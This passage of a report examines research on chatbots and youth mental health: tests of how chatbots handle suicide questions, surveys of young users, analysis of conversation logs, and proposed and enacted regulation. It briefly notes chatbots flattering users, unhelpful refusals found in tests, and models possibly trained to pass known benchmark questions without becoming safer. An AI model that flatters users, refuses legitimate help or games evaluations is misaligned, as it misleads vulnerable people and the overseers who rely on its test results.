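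Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its own, and in 76% of its conversations it recommended outside help again after the change of subject. The chatbots together urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but they asked what was stopping the user from seeking it in only 173 of those.

The researchers could compare an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in every case. Persistence dropped by about half in OpenAI's two pairs and only slightly in the others. Nepal and colleagues could not explain the decline, and they acknowledged that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated users all refused in the same words, and the team used an API without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

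### The planned testing platform

McBain's studies have lagged behind new models. The first appeared eight months after the team collected its data. The March 2026 results took seven months to come out, and by then Nepal and colleagues had tested GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

On RAND's podcast in March 2026, McBain said his team was building a platform to run new models through its benchmarks, "even the day that they come out". The platform does not appear to be public yet. But Cantor and colleagues cite a code repository that RAND has published for evaluating LLMs on mental health, so other researchers may be able to run some of the tests.

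## Surveys of young users and proposals for regulation

McBain's tests show how chatbots answer questions about suicide. To estimate how many people bring their problems to chatbots, he and his colleagues ran two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, drawing and weighting each sample to match the national population.

### Two surveys in 2025

The first survey ran in February and March 2025. According to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025), the team asked 1,058 young people whether they had ever used generative AI, and whether they had sought advice or help from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The team counted anyone who said yes to the second question as having sought mental health advice, whether or not they had a diagnosed condition.

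The team surveyed another 1,009 young people in November 2025 and reported the results the following June in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026).

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had sought mental health advice from a chatbot | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Estimated number nationwide | 5.4 million | 8.2 million |
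| Had sought it, ages 18 to 21 | 22% | 24.1% |
| Users who sought it at least monthly | 66% | 42.8% |
| Users who found it somewhat or very helpful | about 93% | 91.7% |
| Users who had told no one | not asked | 63.3% |

In the second survey, use rose with age, from about 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 to about 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 24% of the oldest group. A quarter of girls and young women had sought advice, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of boys and young men after adjustment for age, race and other characteristics.

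McBain probably led the first survey, though sources disagree. The paper lists him first, and in medical journals the first author has usually done the most work. RAND's podcast host also introduced it as a study he led. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) credits Jonathan Cantor instead, perhaps because he spoke for the team in RAND's press release.

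### How much use really grew

A simple calculation, which appears in neither paper, suggests that the increase is larger than sampling error would produce:

- Rise: 19.2 − 13.1 = 6.1 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.131 × 0.869 ÷ 1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808 ÷ 1,009) = 0.016, or 1.6 points
- 95% margin of error: 1.96 × 1.6 = about 3.2 points

This treats both surveys as simple random samples. Weighting adds uncertainty, but even if it doubled the variance of each estimate, the margin would be about 4.5 points, still less than 6.1.

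The questions also changed between the surveys, so sampling error is not the only concern. In November the team asked about "AI chatbots" rather than "generative AI", and added "stressed" to the list of emotions. Stress is so common among students that adding the word could have brought in people who would have said no in the spring. The samples differed too. The team recruited the first from RAND's American Life Panel, a standing group of people who take surveys online, and from a panel run by the polling company Ipsos (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). It recruited the second from the American Life Panel alone. After weighting, children aged 12 to 14 make up 20% of the second sample, compared with 30% of the first. With the first survey's mix of ages, the November figure would fall to about 18%.

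The share of all young people who sought advice at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. These figures come from multiplying the share who had sought advice by the share of those who did so at least monthly. Nearly all the growth was therefore among people who seek advice less than once a month. Most of it was also among those under 18, whose use roughly doubled while that of young adults hardly changed.

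RAND announced a rise of more than 40% "over the past year". The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the two surveys were only eight or nine months apart. If the rise is real, it was faster than the announcement implies.

### Secrecy and helpfulness

McBain and colleagues estimated that about 5 million young people had sought advice from a chatbot and told nobody. Of all users, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The team knew of no comparable figures on how many young people tell their parents about seeing a therapist, so it is hard to say whether chatbot users are unusually secretive.

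The secrecy matters partly because many users also see physicians. Respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot. These young people use chatbots in addition to medical advice, and their physicians may not know about the second, possibly conflicting, opinion.

More than nine in ten users called the advice helpful, but only 25.0% called it very helpful. The surveys measured how users felt about the advice, not whether it improved their situation. Chatbots also tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. If a teenager describes a fight with a friend and asks who was wrong, a chatbot that takes the teenager's side will probably make them feel better, and they may rate the advice as helpful even if it makes the friendship harder to repair. On the podcast, McBain put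 more weight on the ratings than the paper does. He argued that people would probably stop using chatbots if the answers were lousy, and said he had found them useful for his own problems.

The results for smaller groups are much less reliable. In the first survey, Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to find the advice helpful, and the team suggested that chatbots might lack cultural competency. The second survey did not repeat that finding, but it included only 16 Black users. All of them appear to have found the advice helpful, since the team's regression could not estimate an odds ratio for them.

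### What conversation logs add

Survey answers depend on what people remember, what they are willing to admit and what they think counts as advice, whereas conversation logs show what they typed. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used an LLM to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

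They counted mental health conversations using two definitions. The narrow one required a real person to be explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. The broad one included any mention of mental health, even in passing, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) qualified, about 23 times as many. The team argued that such differences in definition help explain why OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of weekly messages, while Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, reports that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions.

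Both percentages are compatible with the youth surveys, because they are shares of conversations, while the surveys report shares of people. A student who has 499 ChatGPT conversations about homework and one about a breakup would count in a survey as someone who uses it for advice, even though only 0.2% of the student's conversations were for that purpose.

The broad figure is fairly rough. When the team compared the LLM with human reviewers on 370 conversations, the LLM correctly cleared 95% of those that were not about mental health. A 5% error rate across the whole collection would produce about 30,000 false positives, as many conversations as the LLM flagged in total. The error rate in the full collection must therefore have been lower than in the sample, but it is hard to know by how much. The abstract also says the study is about adolescents, but the team did not separate conversations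 by age, and McBain said on the podcast that such collections do not represent all users.

McBain and colleagues recommended that companies and researchers report separately on crises, requests framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or personal conversations. Crises need reliable detection and a route to help, clinical questions need accurate answers, and long personal conversations may need monitoring for emotional dependence.

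### What McBain wants governments to do

McBain set out his first proposals in a New York Times essay on August 25, 2025, *Teens Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. That's Alarming.* The blog post *Chatbots as therapists, and recommendations on how to proceed* (2025) reproduces its main points. He called for clinical trials with teenagers, clear benchmarks for crises, and regulation like that for medical devices. On RAND's podcast, he added regular audits, human review and age checks. In a July 2026 essay for STAT, a health news outlet, he wrote that the growth in use "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem" (RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026)).

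McBain describes his position as a middle path. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) is stricter and rates the risk of teenagers using chatbots for mental health support as "unacceptable", on the grounds that the systems cannot safely handle the full range of conditions. McBain worries more about people who can't get care at all, and hopes they will not be "shy" about talking to AI, so long as it does not replace professionals.

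McBain wants a scientific body to agree on a set of benchmarks, and he wants companies to publish their results in a form that parents and lawmakers can understand. He contrasted this with HealthBench, OpenAI's test of about 5,000 health conversations, which produces a score from zero to one. He could not tell what score counted as good, and he said OpenAI had not published results for its newest models.

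However, it is hard to agree on what a good answer is. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* points out that good therapy depends on the case and the therapist's style, though researchers can approximate a standard. McBain responds by separating safety from quality. Safety rules can be close to yes or no. For example, a chatbot should never help someone attempt suicide, and should refer anyone with suicidal ideation to 988. The distinction is useful, but his team's tests also found unhelpful refusals, which a good benchmark would have to penalise.

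McBain proposes that governments regularly test companies against the benchmarks and impose closer scrutiny or penalties on those that miss their targets until they improve. His reason is that lawsuits and bad publicity put only indirect pressure on companies. Researchers at Stanford have similarly proposed independent evaluators and benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise.

Public benchmarks and audits conflict to some extent. If companies know the questions in advance, they can train their models to pass without making them safer in other conversations. An auditor could keep some questions secret, but then the public could not fully review the test, as McBain's first proposal intends. Publishing the scoring rules and a sample of questions might be a reasonable compromise.

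McBain proposed that AI companies have employees review conversations when a user may be in crisis. He got the idea from a friend at Bumble, a dating app where staff step in when a user sends an offensive message. An AI company would need a classifier to flag conversations in which someone seems to be in danger. An employee would review each one within a set time and, if necessary, contact the person or their parents. McBain acknowledged that this is harder than on a dating app, where the other user can report a problem.

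The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Nearly two-thirds of young users tell no one, and McBain thinks anonymity is a large part of the appeal. A teenager who knows that a stranger may read the conversation and call home might stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and may not tell anyone else. A milder version in the New York Times essay, in which the chatbot connects a teenager at risk to a live therapist, partly addresses this. The therapist would still learn what the teenager had said, but the teenager might be able to choose whether to talk.

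There is also a problem of scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read. For a rough sense of why, suppose that 10 in every 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, and that a classifier is as accurate as the one McBain's team used on the logs, which caught 87% of relevant conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others:

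- Crises flagged: 10 × 0.87 = about 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.05 = about 5,000

A classifier built for emergencies should do much better. But even if it wrongly flagged only one conversation in 1,000, reviewers would read about 100 false alarms to find those nine people.

McBain said that algorithms are good at working out whether a user is under 18, so platforms could limit what teenagers see or how long they spend talking to chatbots. But to estimate someone's age, a company has to analyse their behaviour or ask for identification, which reduces privacy for adults as well. A strict limit could also cut off teenagers who have no other source of support. Age checks would not protect people aged 18 to 21, the group in the surveys most likely to seek advice from chatbots.

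If a company advertises that its chatbot improves mental health, McBain thinks it should have to prove that claim in a clinical trial, as the maker of a medical device would. He told the Harvard Gazette that a product he had seen marketed to schools produced a very modest improvement in distress after one month and none after three, yet its maker could advertise peer-reviewed evidence. In a trial at Dartmouth College, adults who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot reported less depression and anxiety, but McBain cautions that the result may not apply to teenagers or to general-purpose chatbots.

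This rule would leave out most of the conversations that worry McBain, because companies do not sell ChatGPT or Gemini as therapy. It could also encourage a company to drop its health claims without changing the product. McBain would cover general-purpose chatbots with benchmarks and audits instead. The American Medical Association wants federal review whenever a chatbot's output works as clinical care rather than general information, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). That rule would be harder to evade, but regulators would have to decide when advice becomes clinical care.

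### Laws in Illinois and California

State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). McBain has doubts about two earlier laws that take very different approaches.

In 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions. McBain called the ban "kind of severe" and said legislators might have to repeal it if AI therapy proves effective in a few years. He also doubted the state could enforce it, or that it would affect a teenager at home who tells ChatGPT about a fight at school.

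He is probably right about that teenager, but the law also applies outside hospitals and clinics. It bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, so it covers an app that someone uses at home. It does not clearly cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody offers as therapy. Other states have since followed Illinois. Ruder (2026) reports in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* that seven states had banned them by November 2026.

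McBain considered California's approach the most comprehensive. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Chatbots must also remind children that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks. McBain thought these reminders would not achieve much.

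He was also concerned that the law might exempt ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because it does not name them as companion chatbots. However, the law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, rather than by how a company markets it. A court could reasonably apply that definition to a general-purpose chatbot, though this is open to dispute. McBain also said that much of the law would not be enforced until the middle of 2027. Companies do not have to start sending annual reports to the state until July 2027, but people harmed by a violation can already sue.

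Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that most legislation deals with missing guardrails and neglects two other harms, addictive design and damage to children's social skills. This criticism applies to McBain's plan as well as to these laws. He has warned about people who withdraw from others, and the time limits he suggests would address this, but his benchmarks so far concern suicide.

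### The federal position

McBain said in March 2026 that AI companies were essentially regulating themselves at the federal level. Little had changed by November 20, when the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a short overview of chatbots and mental health. It opens with the finding that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, the same result as in McBain's second survey.

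The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies had advertised that their products qualified for faster FDA review, but GAO notes that qualifying does not guarantee approval. Some developers have completed randomised trials or are running them. Experts told GAO that the field needs more high-quality studies and that it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

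The FDA is still deciding what to require. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).
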